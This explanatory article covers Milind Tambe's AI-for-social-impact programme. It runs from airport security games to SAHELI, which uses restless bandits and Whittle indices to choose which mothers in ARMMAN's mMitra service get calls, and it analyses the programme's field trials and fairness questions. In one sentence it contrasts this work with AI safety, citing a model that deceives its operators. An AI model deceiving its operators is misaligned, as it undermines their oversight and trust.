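# Milind Tambe's AI for social impact programme at Harvard

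## What the programme is and how it defines social impact

Milind Tambe is a computer scientist at Harvard University. He and his research group, Teamcore, build algorithms that help nonprofits and public agencies decide where to send staff when there are too few, and test them with the people who do the work. He calls this work "AI for social impact" and "AI for social good" interchangeably. His partners have included airport police, park rangers, and social workers who run HIV prevention for homeless youth. The programme's best-known system, SAHELI, chose which women enrolled with ARMMAN, an Indian maternal-health nonprofit, would get a phone call from a health worker. Policing and maternal health present a similar mathematical problem, because in both an organisation has a fixed number of people to send and a much larger number of places or patients that could use them.

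### From airport patrols to public health

Tambe left India for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, finished it in 1991, and later spent 25 years on the faculty of the University of Southern California (USC). His early research was on teamwork among software agents, programs that act on their own and have to coordinate, and he led student teams into robot soccer tournaments. In 2007 the chief of security at Los Angeles International Airport called him. According to a profile by Harvard's Mittal Institute (2022), the airport had several entry roads and a limited number of checkpoints and canine patrols, and the chief needed to know where to put them.

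A fixed patrol schedule works poorly because an attacker can learn it by watching the airport. Spreading patrols evenly at random wastes them, since an attack on a crowded terminal would kill more people than an attack on a quiet one. Tambe and his students treated the problem as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker responds. The defender chooses how likely each target is to have a guard. The attacker knows those probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and strikes where he expects to gain most. Solving the game means finding the probabilities that leave the defender best off, given how the attacker will respond.

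Suppose one patrol protects two terminals. The defender loses 3 from a successful attack on the first terminal and 1 from a successful attack on the second. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and an attack on a guarded terminal achieves nothing. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and the defender loses 1. If the patrol tosses a coin each morning to choose a terminal, the attacker goes to the first and the expected loss is 1.5. If the patrol guards the first terminal on three days in four, picked at random, the expected loss is 0.75 whichever terminal is attacked, and no other split does better.

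The real game had many more targets, and its payoffs differed for the two sides. According to Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) in *AI for Social Impact*, a retrospective that Tambe co-wrote, the Los Angeles payoffs came from long consultation with airport safety experts, who based them on the number of lives at risk in each part of the airport at different times of day. The resulting system, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), was as far as they know the first deployed use of game theory to recommend security operations.

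The airport police thought ARMOR worked and kept it for ten years. They also saw a significant increase in seizures of firearms and drugs after they began using it. But attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could count the ones ARMOR prevented, and there was no comparison group to show whether it caused the rise in seizures. The Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a related system in 2009 to assign marshals to flights, and the US Coast Guard adopted another to protect ports and ferries. The Mittal Institute credits the research with saving US agencies more than $100 million, but doesn't give the calculation.

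Conservation came next, because protecting a park with a few dozen rangers from an unknown number of poachers is much the same problem as protecting an airport. The health work grew out of an idea about counterterrorism. Tambe had begun to wonder whether social networks could be used to keep people from becoming terrorists, and colleagues in social work saw that the same idea might help prevent suicide and HIV. In 2016 he co-founded USC's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, a joint venture of the engineering and social work schools.

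He moved to Harvard in August 2019 as a professor and director of its Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS). In the announcement by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, he said he was drawn by the chance to work with researchers in public health, medicine, sustainability and ethics. A month later Yagnik (2019), in *Google Research India*, announced a new Google laboratory in Bangalore, with Tambe on a joint appointment as Director of AI for Social Good. There he started a service that matches AI researchers with nonprofits. It made six matches in 2020 and 30 in 2021, and Google gave the first six projects both money and technical help, according to its *Progress from a year of AI for Social Good*. His post is no longer limited to the Indian laboratory. Google Research's *Milind Tambe* page now calls him Principal Scientist and Director of "AI for Social Good"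 at Google DeepMind, while his biography for the *Workshop on AI for HIV prevention* (2026) lists the same job at Google Research.

### Three conditions for social impact

By 2020 the programme had done enough work for Perrault and colleagues to offer what they called a rough definition of the field, with three conditions. Measurable social impact must be a first-class aim that the researchers set out to demonstrate, whereas most AI research can leave others to discover its uses years later. The research must focus mainly on vulnerable groups, "disadvantaged or endangered", that lack the resources to commission it themselves. And it should be in an area that AI research has neglected, since problems of interest to companies or governments have always found funding. Together, these conditions come close to limiting the field to research that no one would have done without a social aim.

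A commercial chatbot fails that test. Its users may include the very poor, and it may well do more good in total than everything Tambe's group has deployed, but a company would have built it anyway. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, using ChatGPT as their example. The term therefore defines a kind of research by its purpose and its beneficiaries, not by how much good the technology does.

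The programme's own airport work also fits the definition poorly. Air travellers as a group do not lack means, and the agencies that protect them are the kind of funder the third condition rules out. Measurable impact is also doubtful, for the reasons already given. Perrault and colleagues write that they include ARMOR "for completeness", as the project that inspired the rest, yet they also count it among their 12 years of AI for social impact. The definition fits the programme of 2020 far better than the programme of 2007, perhaps because the researchers learned what they were after by moving into conservation and health.

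Tambe's group uses AI to combat harms such as disease and poaching. This work is distinct from AI safety, although the names are easy to confuse. AI safety researchers study harm that comes from AI systems themselves, such as a model that deceives its operators. The two concerns overlap where the tool itself can do harm. For example, an algorithm that rations health workers can ration them unfairly. Perrault and colleagues list fairness as "an emerging concern" and leave open how to reconcile a partner organisation's idea of fairness with the definitions that algorithm designers use.

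### From data to deployment

The group organises its projects as what it calls the data-to-deployment pipeline, which has four stages.

It begins with immersion, in which researchers visit the site, collect whatever records exist, and work out who makes decisions, what those people know, what they can do and what they give up by doing it. Where the researchers cannot find out, they assume the worst. For example, they could not ask terrorists what they knew about the patrols at Los Angeles, so they assumed that an attacker would have learned the patrol probabilities.

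The next step is a predictive model, which estimates whatever the decision depends on and nobody can observe directly, such as which patients are likely to stop taking their medicine. In Mumbai, Tambe's group had records of tuberculosis patients' daily doses and wanted to forecast who would miss future ones. The records showed that missed doses often preceded a run of good adherence, probably because a health worker had noticed the gap and stepped in. A model that ignored these interventions would wrongly rate patients who miss doses as low risk. The group's analysis therefore took into account the rules health workers followed when deciding whether to intervene. On the Mumbai data, the corrected method identified 21% more high-risk patients than the rules of thumb then in use, and caught 76% more missed doses.

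The third stage is a prescriptive algorithm, which uses the predictions and the budget to work out a plan. The security game is one such algorithm, and it shows why this stage needs its own mathematics. If guards protected the most likely target every day, the attacker would just go somewhere else.

The last step is the field test, in which the group compares its plan with existing practice. Perrault and colleagues call this the only way to confirm that a project has achieved its aim, because every model simplifies. One of their examples is a project on fare evasion on the Los Angeles rail system, which they admit has limited social importance. They chose it because fare evasion, unlike terrorism, happens every day and can be counted. The first patrol schedules failed as soon as officers tried to follow them, because a late train or a medical emergency made the rest of an officer's schedule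 useless. The group then rebuilt the planner around a Markov decision process, a model that gives the best next move from any situation, so that an interrupted officer could resume from anywhere. In a 21-day comparison in 2013, officers using the new version caught significantly more evaders than the usual patrols did. This is much better evidence for the security side of the programme than the airport seizures.

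### Tambe's case for working this way

Tambe has worked hard to persuade other computer scientists to do the same. In his first letter as director of CRCS, he urged them to choose projects that could reach the field soon, to go there themselves because users know things that researchers can't learn in a laboratory, and to find partners in other disciplines. He also addressed the worry that such work distracts from real research, writing that social problems produce new technical problems for computer science, so researchers don't have to choose between the two. He made the same point in 2024, in a lecture on receiving an award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. AIhub's *#AAAI2024 invited talk* (2024) reports him as saying that social impact and innovation in AI go hand in hand.

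The fare-evasion project supports Tambe's claim, since late trains led directly to a new kind of patrol planner. But Majumdar and colleagues' interviews with 26 researchers in the area give a reason to be careful with this argument. The criticism comes from people sympathetic to the work, and one of the paper's authors, Amulya Yadav, took his doctorate under Tambe. One interviewee used to "smuggle" field projects into papers about methods, and spent a lot of effort on technical improvements that "really were not that useful". One author admits adding trivial theorems about computational difficulty to satisfy reviewers. Some of the new computer science that comes out of social problems is therefore produced because conferences demand it. This makes a long list of new algorithms weak evidence for Tambe's claim, and one has to check whether the people in the field needed them.

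Perrault and colleagues wanted reviewers to judge social impact research by different standards, giving credit for slow data collection, modelling done with outside experts and field studies. AAAI's conference adopted similar standards for a special track in 2019 and 2020. But incentives remain a problem. In the 2025 interviews, researchers described doctoral students who spent months on engineering with no clear route to a paper while their peers published three a year.

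### Good for whom?

Critics outside computer science have worried more about the word "good" than about reviewers. Thomas (2021), in *Doing Data Science for Social Good, Responsibly*, complained that the label often leaves unclear who benefits, and that it covers useful help to nonprofits, corporate publicity and well-meant projects that end in surveillance of marginalised people. Aula and Bowles (2023), in *Stepping back from Data and AI for Good*, think the vagueness was deliberate at first. They trace the label from a 2011 volunteer scheme through a University of Chicago fellowship to programmes at the United Nations and Google, and argue that a loose idea of goodness let its promoters claim almost any project as part of a growing field. They also see the influence of companies with technology to promote. Of 88 posts on the website of the UN's AI for Good programme, 55% featured a private-sector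 partner. They advise computer scientists to step back and stop promoting such initiatives uncritically.

Joyojeet Pal made an earlier and more fundamental objection in a 2017 article, *The fallacy of good*, whose subtitle refers to marginalised populations as "design motivation". In Majumdar and colleagues' summary, Pal argues that many projects of this kind risk treating such people as objects of technological experiment, without engaging much with the circumstances they live in.

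The charge of vagueness is fairly weak in Tambe's case, because the 2020 definition specifies whom the research is for and requires measuring whether it helped. He has also been modest about the technology. In a post on Google's India blog, he and Gupta, the head of the Bangalore laboratory, wrote that AI "is not a magic wand". The worry about corporate influence is harder to dismiss. Google pays part of Tambe's salary and has funded projects in its social-good scheme, and Yagnik announced that the Bangalore laboratory would work on improving Google's own products as well as on health and farming. These ties are a reason to want outside evaluation, though they do not show that Google's interests distorted any particular project.

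The programme is weakest on the question of who decides what counts as good. Perrault and colleagues describe immersion as learning to see the problem from the perspective of "the decision-making agent", which in practice means the police force, the park authority or the nonprofit. The people affected by the decisions need not have any say. Majumdar and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the affected communities must help to design the system. Members of the Harvard group had already moved in that direction with *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a framework that puts communities' needs at the centre of a project. It combines participatory design with the capabilities approach, a theory in philosophy and economics that judges well-being by what people are able to do and be. The framework is a serious answer to objections like Pal's, but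 it only helps if projects follow it, and the 2020 pipeline has no stage at which the affected people can refuse.

The doubts of Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, grew out of practical experience. As a new graduate in the Chicago fellowship, he helped build a model that told the city of Memphis which run-down properties most needed attention. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that the city had no money to act on the results and no staff to maintain the software, which soon stopped working. Tambe's method guards against the funding problem because it starts from the staff and budget a partner already has, but it offers less protection against the maintenance problem. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (2026), a paper from his group, acknowledges this weakness when it describes a "deployment bottleneck" that keeps successful projects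 from spreading.

### The closure of CRCS

CRCS, the programme's home at Harvard, closed at the end of the 2024–25 academic year. It dated from 2005 and covered more than Tambe's own research, including privacy, accessibility and the fair division of goods. Stuart Shieber, Greg Morrisett, Salil Vadhan, Margo Seltzer and Jim Waldo directed it before Tambe. He narrowed its focus to public health, conservation and questions of fairness within those fields, and added workshops and a summer fellowship to its seminars and postdoctoral posts. In *CRCS closes after 20 years*, Tambe told members that the engineering school's leadership had decided to close it after reviewing the "financial challenges and uncertainties" facing the school and the university.

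Tambe kept his professorship and his post at Google, and the research has continued. In March 2026 Harvard hosted the two-day HIV workshop, which brought his group together with the World Health Organization, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and other public health bodies. He spoke there about choosing whom to test when tests are scarce. Google's page and Harvard Kennedy School's *Milind Tambe* are out of date and still describe him as the director of CRCS, while his biography for the workshop omits the role.

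## How the programme decides which mothers to call

ARMMAN's mMitra service phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health messages. A health worker signs each woman up at a hospital or her home. She then receives messages of one or two minutes that match her stage of pregnancy and later her child's age, until the child turns one. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), the programme's own history of the project.

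The reasons are often practical. *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023) describes six weeks of fieldwork among the staff who ran the service, under the pseudonym "mCare". Two of the paper's four authors worked for Google and ARMMAN, so it is not an outside audit, but it describes problems openly. A team leader estimated that husbands answered about 40% of service calls, because they often keep the phone. Some women had no credit, and some had forgotten signing up and took the messages for spam. Many moved to their parents' home around the ninth month and left the phone behind.

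A service call from a health worker can fix some of these problems. ARMMAN also tried text messages and found that live calls worked best, although they cost the most. In 2022 about 20,000 women enrolled each month, but staff could make only 1,000 calls a week, according to *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022). Even if nobody got a second call, staff could reach little more than a fifth of new enrollees.

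Tambe's group first built a model that predicted who would drop out. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) explain why the group gave it up. It can flag far more women than staff can call, with no way to choose among them each week. A high risk of dropping out also doesn't mean that a call would help.

### The restless bandit

The group used a model called a restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the textbook problem, a gambler chooses which machines to play, and each machine changes only when it is played. In a restless bandit, the machines also change when nobody plays them. This fits mMitra, because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls.

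The model counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Four transition probabilities give her chance of being engaged next week, depending on whether she is engaged this week and whether she gets a call. The reward is 1 for each week she is engaged and 0 otherwise, and a discount factor makes later weeks count somewhat less. The planner can make at most K calls a week and chooses whom to call to maximise the total reward across all the women.

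The model assumes that a mother's state next week depends only on her state this week and on whether she gets a call, so a woman who has just missed her first week in months has the same chance of returning as she would after a month without listening. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024), which describes a later system for a different service, lists this assumption among SAHELI's limitations. The model also keeps its probabilities fixed, although a woman who goes to her parents' home to give birth will probably listen less for a while. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*, developed a method that lets the probabilities change over time. The reward counts listening, not health, a limitation that *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes in all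 of ARMMAN's call-scheduling systems up to then. A later trial did ask about health behaviour.

Even this simple model is too big to solve exactly. The women affect one another only through the limited number of calls, but this links all the decisions, because calling one woman leaves fewer calls for the others. The first trial's bandit had 7,668 women, each in one of two states, so there were 2^7668 possible combinations, a number with more than 2,300 digits. An exact plan would need the best set of calls for each combination. The problem is PSPACE-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient exact method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

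### The Whittle index

The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a way round this in 1988. His method considers each woman separately and asks how much a call to her is worth. Imagine that the planner receives a small payment, or subsidy, every week that it does *not* call her. If the subsidy is tiny, calling may still be the better choice. If it is large, the planner will leave her alone and take the money. The Whittle index is the smallest subsidy at which the two choices are equally good:

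W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here, s is her current state, λ is the subsidy, and Q is the total discounted reward, including subsidies, that the planner can expect after that choice if it chooses well from then on. Software usually finds λ by repeatedly testing a value and halving the range that must contain the answer. Staff then call the K women with the highest indices. The rule isn't always optimal, but under certain technical conditions it approaches the optimum as the number of women grows.

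A simplified case shows what raises a woman's index. Suppose a call makes a difference only when she is not engaged. Let q0 be her chance of re-engaging without a call, q1 her chance with one, r her chance of staying engaged, and b the discount factor, set at 0.9.

First work out how much better it is to have her engaged this week than not. Call this D. An engaged week earns 1 immediately. It also raises her chance of being engaged next week from q0 to r, which is worth a further b(r − q0)D. The planner collects the subsidy in either state, so it cancels out. Therefore D = 1 + b(r − q0)D, which gives D = 1/(1 − b(r − q0)). A call raises her chance of being engaged next week by q1 − q0, and the subsidy has to match the value of that gain:

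W = b(q1 − q0) / (1 − b(r − q0))

| Woman | q0 | q1 | r | Gain from a call (q1 − q0) | Value of being engaged (D) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.57 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 0.05 |

A call is most likely to bring back B, but she will probably stop listening again a week later. A is harder to win back but tends to keep listening once she returns, so the programme calls her first. It calls C last because she hardly responds to calls.

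A planner that looked only one week ahead would call B. Mate and colleagues tested this short-sighted rule in simulations designed to expose its weakness. Some of the simulated women dropped out for good if nobody called them, and others occasionally missed a week but returned on their own. The rule did worse than choosing women at random, while the Whittle index did well throughout.

### Where the probabilities come from

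Nobody knows a woman's q0, q1 or r on the day she enrols. ARMMAN has only her registration form, which covers her age, education, income bracket, number of children, stage of pregnancy, language, preferred time for messages and who owns the phone. Waiting to observe her doesn't solve the problem, because a pregnancy is short and calls are rare. Liang and colleagues say ARMMAN can call about 2% of the women it serves each week, so there is no record of how most women respond to a call.

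The group therefore pooled women who behaved alike. For the first trial, it took the records of 4,238 women who had enrolled in 2020 and sorted them into 40 clusters by how they moved between being engaged and not engaged when nobody called. It then combined the records within each cluster to estimate the effect of a call, and trained a second model to predict a new woman's cluster from her registration form. SAHELI used 20 clusters, each with one index for engaged women and one for women who are not engaged, so the system needs only 40 indices, few enough for a small nonprofit to compute.

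Grouping women into clusters makes the scores less precise. A, B and C are really types, and two women in the same cluster and state get the same score even if their lives are very different. Verma and colleagues tested how well the registration form predicts women's behaviour without calls, and the average error was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for everyone could never be wrong by more than 0.5. Part of the error is probably measurement noise, since the predictions were checked against a few weeks of listening, which is a poor measure of anyone's true probabilities. Adding six weeks of each woman's own listening reduced the error only to 0.37. The group used the form alone because it spread women more evenly over the clusters. When one cluster holds far more women than staff can call, the choice among them is random.

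Even so, in the first week of the trial, staff using the scores called only women who were not engaged, all from four clusters. In a comparison group, staff called women in order of enrolment. Those calls were spread over 20 clusters, and 36% went to women who were already engaged.

### Training a model on its decisions

This approach is called two-stage learning. The first stage fits a model to past behaviour as accurately as possible, and the second computes the indices from its predictions. The weakness is that training does not account for how each error affects the choice of whom to call. Suppose the programme can call only one of A, B and C. If the model puts C's chance of staying engaged at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, her index rises to only 0.11 and the call still goes to A. If it puts A's chance at 0.6 when it is really 0.9, her index falls to 0.49 and the call goes to B, even though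 this error is smaller.

Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the calls that follow from its predictions. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out how to do this for a problem of ARMMAN's size. A neural network with adjustable weights w turns registration data into probabilities P. These give Whittle indices W, the indices give a calling policy π, and the policy gets a score E for how much listening it would have produced. Training has to know how a small change in the weights would alter the final score, and the chain rule of calculus breaks that into four steps:

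dE/dw = dE/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dP × dP/dw

From right to left, the four terms describe how the weights affect the probabilities, how the probabilities affect the indices, how the indices affect who gets called, and how the calls affect the score. Standard methods handle the first and last terms, but the middle two were obstacles.

Choosing the top K women gives training no useful slope to follow, because a slightly higher index usually changes nothing but occasionally moves a woman onto the list. Wang and colleagues replaced this sharp cut-off with a probability of selection that rises smoothly with each woman's index. The search for the subsidy has no usable slope either, but once it has finished, the planner's best action in each state is known. The index is then the solution of a set of linear equations, so its slope can be calculated. In the simplified case above, raising r by 0.01 adds about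 0.03 to A's index and less than 0.001 to C's, so training can concentrate on A.

The group has to estimate the score E from old records, because nobody has tried the new policy yet. The estimate gives more weight to past decisions that the new policy would also have made. The records contain few calls, so the evidence is limited. On ARMMAN's data, decision-focused learning predicted behaviour slightly less accurately than two-stage learning but did much better on the estimated score. It also did better in a separate simulation. The group later compared the two methods in a field trial.

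### A week of SAHELI

SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022, and the project ran until the summer of 2025. The telephone company logged how long each woman listened. At the start of every week, the software used those logs to update each woman's state and rank the women.

Two rules removed women from the list before staff saw it. The first dropped anyone who had not listened to a single message in six weeks, because the number was probably wrong or the woman not pregnant. The second set a minimum gap between calls to the same woman. The group originally set this gap at three weeks, but a first call re-engaged 30% of women who were not engaged, while a second call three weeks later re-engaged only 20%, so ARMMAN and the group lengthened the gap to 12 weeks.

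An app then assigned women who had enrolled at a hospital to the ARMMAN supervisor stationed there, and the rest at random to call-centre staff. Callers tried up to three times to reach each woman. They could see her name, age, stage of pregnancy and earlier call attempts, but not how much she had been listening. Ismail and colleagues report that ARMMAN kept the AI in the background so that callers would use their own judgement, though they think showing some of this information might help.

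The software selected which women to call, and the caller handled the conversation. She picked the language, often guessing from the woman's name. If the husband answered, she found out when he would be home, or asked him to record the messages for his wife. She corrected delivery dates, changed phone numbers and answered questions about health. Hospital supervisors had often met the women in person, and more of their calls got through.

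The model assigns a reward of 1 for each week a mother is engaged, so some of the most valuable calls received no reward. One supervisor reached a man whose wife had died in childbirth and whose phone was still receiving the messages. He wept and asked her to stop them. Callers also switched off messages to women who had miscarried, many of whom had struggled to opt out.

### Benefit and need

The index ranks C last for a call, even though she is the least likely of the three women to come back without help. It therefore does not rank women by need, although one health worker told researchers that SAHELI let staff target "those who need this call the most".

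There is a good case for calling C last. About 33 calls to women like her would bring one back for a week, compared with two calls to women like B. Need of this kind also doesn't narrow the choice much. Mate and colleagues classed a woman as "non-recoverable" if her chance of returning unaided was below 0.2, and 48% of the women in the first trial were in that group. A, B and C would be in it too. Since almost everyone in mMitra is poor, the ranking is mostly a choice among people who would qualify for help under any reasonable rule.

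But C may ignore calls because she is worse off. Ismail and colleagues found that shared phones and unreliable networks were more likely to affect marginalised women. Ranking women by response can therefore mean that a woman gets less help because she is disadvantaged. Her low index shows only that phone calls don't work well for women like her. A home visit might, but SAHELI could offer only calls. The six-week rule carries the same risk, since a woman whose husband takes the phone to work can be mistaken for a wrong number. Staff agreed that these women mattered, but callers became discouraged when nobody picked up. The developers considered using an automatic dialler to check which numbers still rang.

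ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour women with less education and lower incomes, and Verma and colleagues found that it did. Women with no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those SAHELI selected. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those selected. The income figures are unreliable because hospital supervisors often guessed a family's income from the husband's job or the type of phone. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, partly to protect the women, so nobody could check for bias on either.

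These checks can't answer the question about C, because SAHELI could call many poor and uneducated women and still pass over the hardest to reach among them. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering it. It found that the quarter of women who had listened least beforehand gained the most from SAHELI, averaging 39 extra seconds of listening over three months, compared with 12 for the whole group. That is good evidence that the system didn't just serve women who were already keen. But the lowest quarter includes women like A as well as women like C, and an average can't show which of them gained.

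Researchers have also tried to build fairness into the algorithm. In *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Varakantham (2022) add constraints meant to give different people and communities a fair share of help, and report little loss of total benefit in their experiments. Varakantham also worked on the first ARMMAN trial. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) surveys other rules, including one that guarantees everyone a turn within a fixed period. ARMMAN could not have followed that rule, because it had enough calls for only a fifth of its new enrolments. The programme's own work on equity includes *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), which makes equity part of the planner's objective and criticises an earlier rule for ignoring whether a person needs help to do better.

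A simpler option is to make some women's engaged weeks count for more. The index rises in proportion to the reward, so an engaged week for C would have to count about 21 times as much as one for A for C to come first. Few people would choose a weight that high, but a smaller one could change the order among women whose scores are close. The group has since built a tool that lets staff state such priorities in ordinary language, but someone still has to choose the priorities. When Ismail and colleagues did their fieldwork, ARMMAN and the developers had never defined what a fair model would be and were just trying to make each version fairer than the last.

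## What the trials in India found

Tambe's group and ARMMAN tested the call-scheduling system in field experiments between 2021 and 2024. Most measured listening, which earlier research had linked to health. Google Research's *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* (2022) reports that regular listening was associated with a 17% increase in infants who tripled their birth weight by the end of the year, and a 36% increase in women who knew why iron tablets matter. In two of the experiments, women also answered questions about their health.

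### April 2021: the bandit against calls in rotation

The first trial covered 23,003 women who enrolled in February and March 2021. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of about 7,668. In the bandit group, staff called about 225 women a week, chosen by the restless bandit. In the rotation group, staff called the same number in order of enrolment, as charities often do. ARMMAN made no calls of its own to the control group, although women in all three groups could request one. The callers didn't know which group a woman belonged to. In seven weeks they called about a fifth of the women in each of the bandit and rotation groups.

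Mate and colleagues measured what they called cumulative engagement drops. Each week they counted how far the number of engaged women in a group had fallen since the start, and they added up these shortfalls. A woman who was engaged at the start and then stopped listening for three weeks adds three drops, while one who was not engaged at the start but listens for one week cancels a drop.

The control group had 1,944 drops. The bandit group had 622 fewer (32%), and the rotation group had 101 fewer (5%). The bandit result has a p-value of 0.044, which means that if the calls had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that figure is below 5%. The rotation result (p = 0.740) could easily be due to chance.

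AIhub reported the 32% as a cut in the programme's "drop-out rate", but the trial did not count how many women left mMitra. The 32% is a relative reduction in a fairly small loss of engagement. The control group lost about 8% of the roughly 25,600 engaged weeks it would have had if engagement had stayed at its starting level. The bandit group lost about 5%.

The comparison with the control group shows that calls chosen by the bandit helped. The comparison with rotation tests whether the choice of women mattered, because both groups got the same number of calls. The bandit group had 28% fewer drops than the rotation group (p = 0.098), which Mate and colleagues call significant only because they use a 10% threshold. They also report that 31% of the non-engaged women whom the bandit picked in the first week were listening by week seven, compared with 14% of those called in rotation. The two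 methods picked different women, which weakens this evidence, because some of the bandit's choices might have started listening again without a call.

### Two follow-ups with little effect

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes two further tests of the same approach. One began in January 2022 with 44,000 women and 250 calls a week in each group that received calls, and the other in May 2022 with 15,000 women and 175 calls a week. The bandit did not prevent a significant number of drops in either test. The researchers had retrained the model before each test on records from the previous one. Its predictions of women's behaviour were more accurate in May 2022 than in April 2021, but the results were worse.

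To find out why, the researchers looked at the 200 women whom the system ranked highest each week and worked out where each would have ranked if the system had known how she would really behave. On average, the women's ranks were off by 44% of the length of the list in April 2021, 50% in January 2022 and 49% in May 2022. Choosing 200 women at random would give an error of just under 50%, so on this measure the two later rankings were hardly better than chance. The measure is noisy because it relies on a few weeks of listening and on guesses about how uncalled women would have responded, but it matches the results in the field. SAHELI went into everyday service between the January and May 2022 tests.

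### Decision-focused learning in the field

Decision-focused learning is aimed at this problem because it trains the model on the quality of the resulting calls. In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues compared it with the older two-stage method, which trains for accurate prediction. They divided 9,000 women who had enrolled between April and June 2022 into three groups of 3,000. For six weeks, staff called 300 women a week in each of two groups, using a different method for each, and made no calls to the third. The researchers then tracked everyone's listening for four more weeks.

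| Trial and method | Calls | Drops prevented | Cut compared with no calls | p-value | Calls per drop prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rotation | about 1,575 | 101 | 5% | 0.740 | 16 |
| 2021, two-stage bandit | about 1,575 | 622 | 32% | 0.044 | 2.5 |
| 2022, two-stage bandit | 1,800 | 181 | 10% | 0.48 | 10 |
| 2022, decision-focused bandit | 1,800 | 560 | 31% | 0.024 | 3 |

Both 2022 counts are relative to the control group, which had 1,765 drops, so the decision-focused group prevented 379 more drops than the two-stage group. In the programme's own history, Verma and colleagues put this difference at 560. That would bring the decision-focused group's total to 741, or 42% of the control group's drops, but they report a 31% cut in the same chapter.

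Decision-focused learning clearly did better than no calls. It is less certain that it did better than the two-stage method, because the published tests on drops compare each method only with the control group. A rough calculation from the published coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the difference between the two methods. The researchers did find a significant difference in how much listening changed after a call. In the two weeks after a call, women in the decision-focused group listened to 17 seconds more of each message than in the two weeks before, compared with 7 seconds more in the two-stage group. As in 2021, though, the two methods selected different women to call.

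By then, slightly different versions of the two-stage bandit had shown a significant effect in one of four tests. The case for SAHELI's later form therefore depends heavily on the decision-focused trial.

### Why these trials are hard to analyse

Everyone in the treatment group of an ordinary drug trial gets the drug, but in these trials a woman gets a call only if her score is higher than those of other women in her group. This links the women's results, while standard statistical tests assume that they are independent. The results are also noisy, because about four fifths of the bandit group in 2021 never got a call. Their listening provides no evidence of whether calls work, but it still affects the group's average.

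In *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) proposed reshuffling the participants after the trial. If two women in different groups could have swapped places without changing who got a call, the outcome of that imaginary trial is already known, because everyone would have been treated as they actually were. Averaging over many such swaps removes some of the luck in who landed in which group, and cut the estimates' error by up to about 70%. But the method doesn't provide confidence intervals, so it can't show whether an effect is statistically significant.

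Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, found a simpler solution. They run the algorithm on the control group as well and note whom it would have picked, although nobody calls those women. The estimate is then:

effect of a call = average result of the women called − average result of the women the algorithm would have called in the control group

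The calculation excludes everyone else, which removes the noise they add. The researchers showed that this gives valid confidence intervals when the groups are large. In their simulations, the intervals were usually about a third as wide as those from comparing whole groups. The simulations also gave some reassurance about the earlier trials, because the older intervals were roughly correct, though very wide.

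The researchers then reanalysed the 9,000-woman trial. They could not establish that the two-stage method had any benefit on average across all 1,800 women called, and the interval for the decision-focused method started at about zero. One reason is that staff called 60% of each group, so by the last weeks they had already called the algorithm's best candidates and were calling women it predicted would gain little.

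The results were better for women called early. The decision-focused method had a clear positive effect on women called in the first week, and the effect remained significant for every cut-off up to the fifth week. Even the two-stage method had a significant effect in the early weeks once Boehmer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups. Extending the follow-up from 10 weeks to 25 strengthened some of the results, which suggests that the benefit of a call lasts. The researchers ran these analyses after the fact and tried several cut-offs and time spans. But the early weeks are the better guide to ordinary service, where staff can reach only the small share of women near the top of the algorithm's list.

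### From listening to health

More listening is only useful if it changes what women know or do. The programme first tested this with 60,464 women who enrolled in the second half of 2022. Staff called about 12,000 of them, and a year later interviewers asked 20 questions about health and the service to some of the women who were poorer, less educated or without their own phone. According to *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, women who got calls listened to about 7 seconds more of each message than similar women in the control group, or 89 seconds more over 12 messages (95% confidence interval 46 to 133). This is strong evidence that calls increase listening.

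The answers to the health questions were inconclusive. In the main analysis of 218 pairs of women, those who got calls had a higher overall score, but the p-value was 0.13. The choice of pairs also favoured the calls, because the researchers kept a pair only if the called woman had moved up in the listening rankings after her call, and they set no such condition for her partner in the control group. When they included everyone, the difference was smaller.

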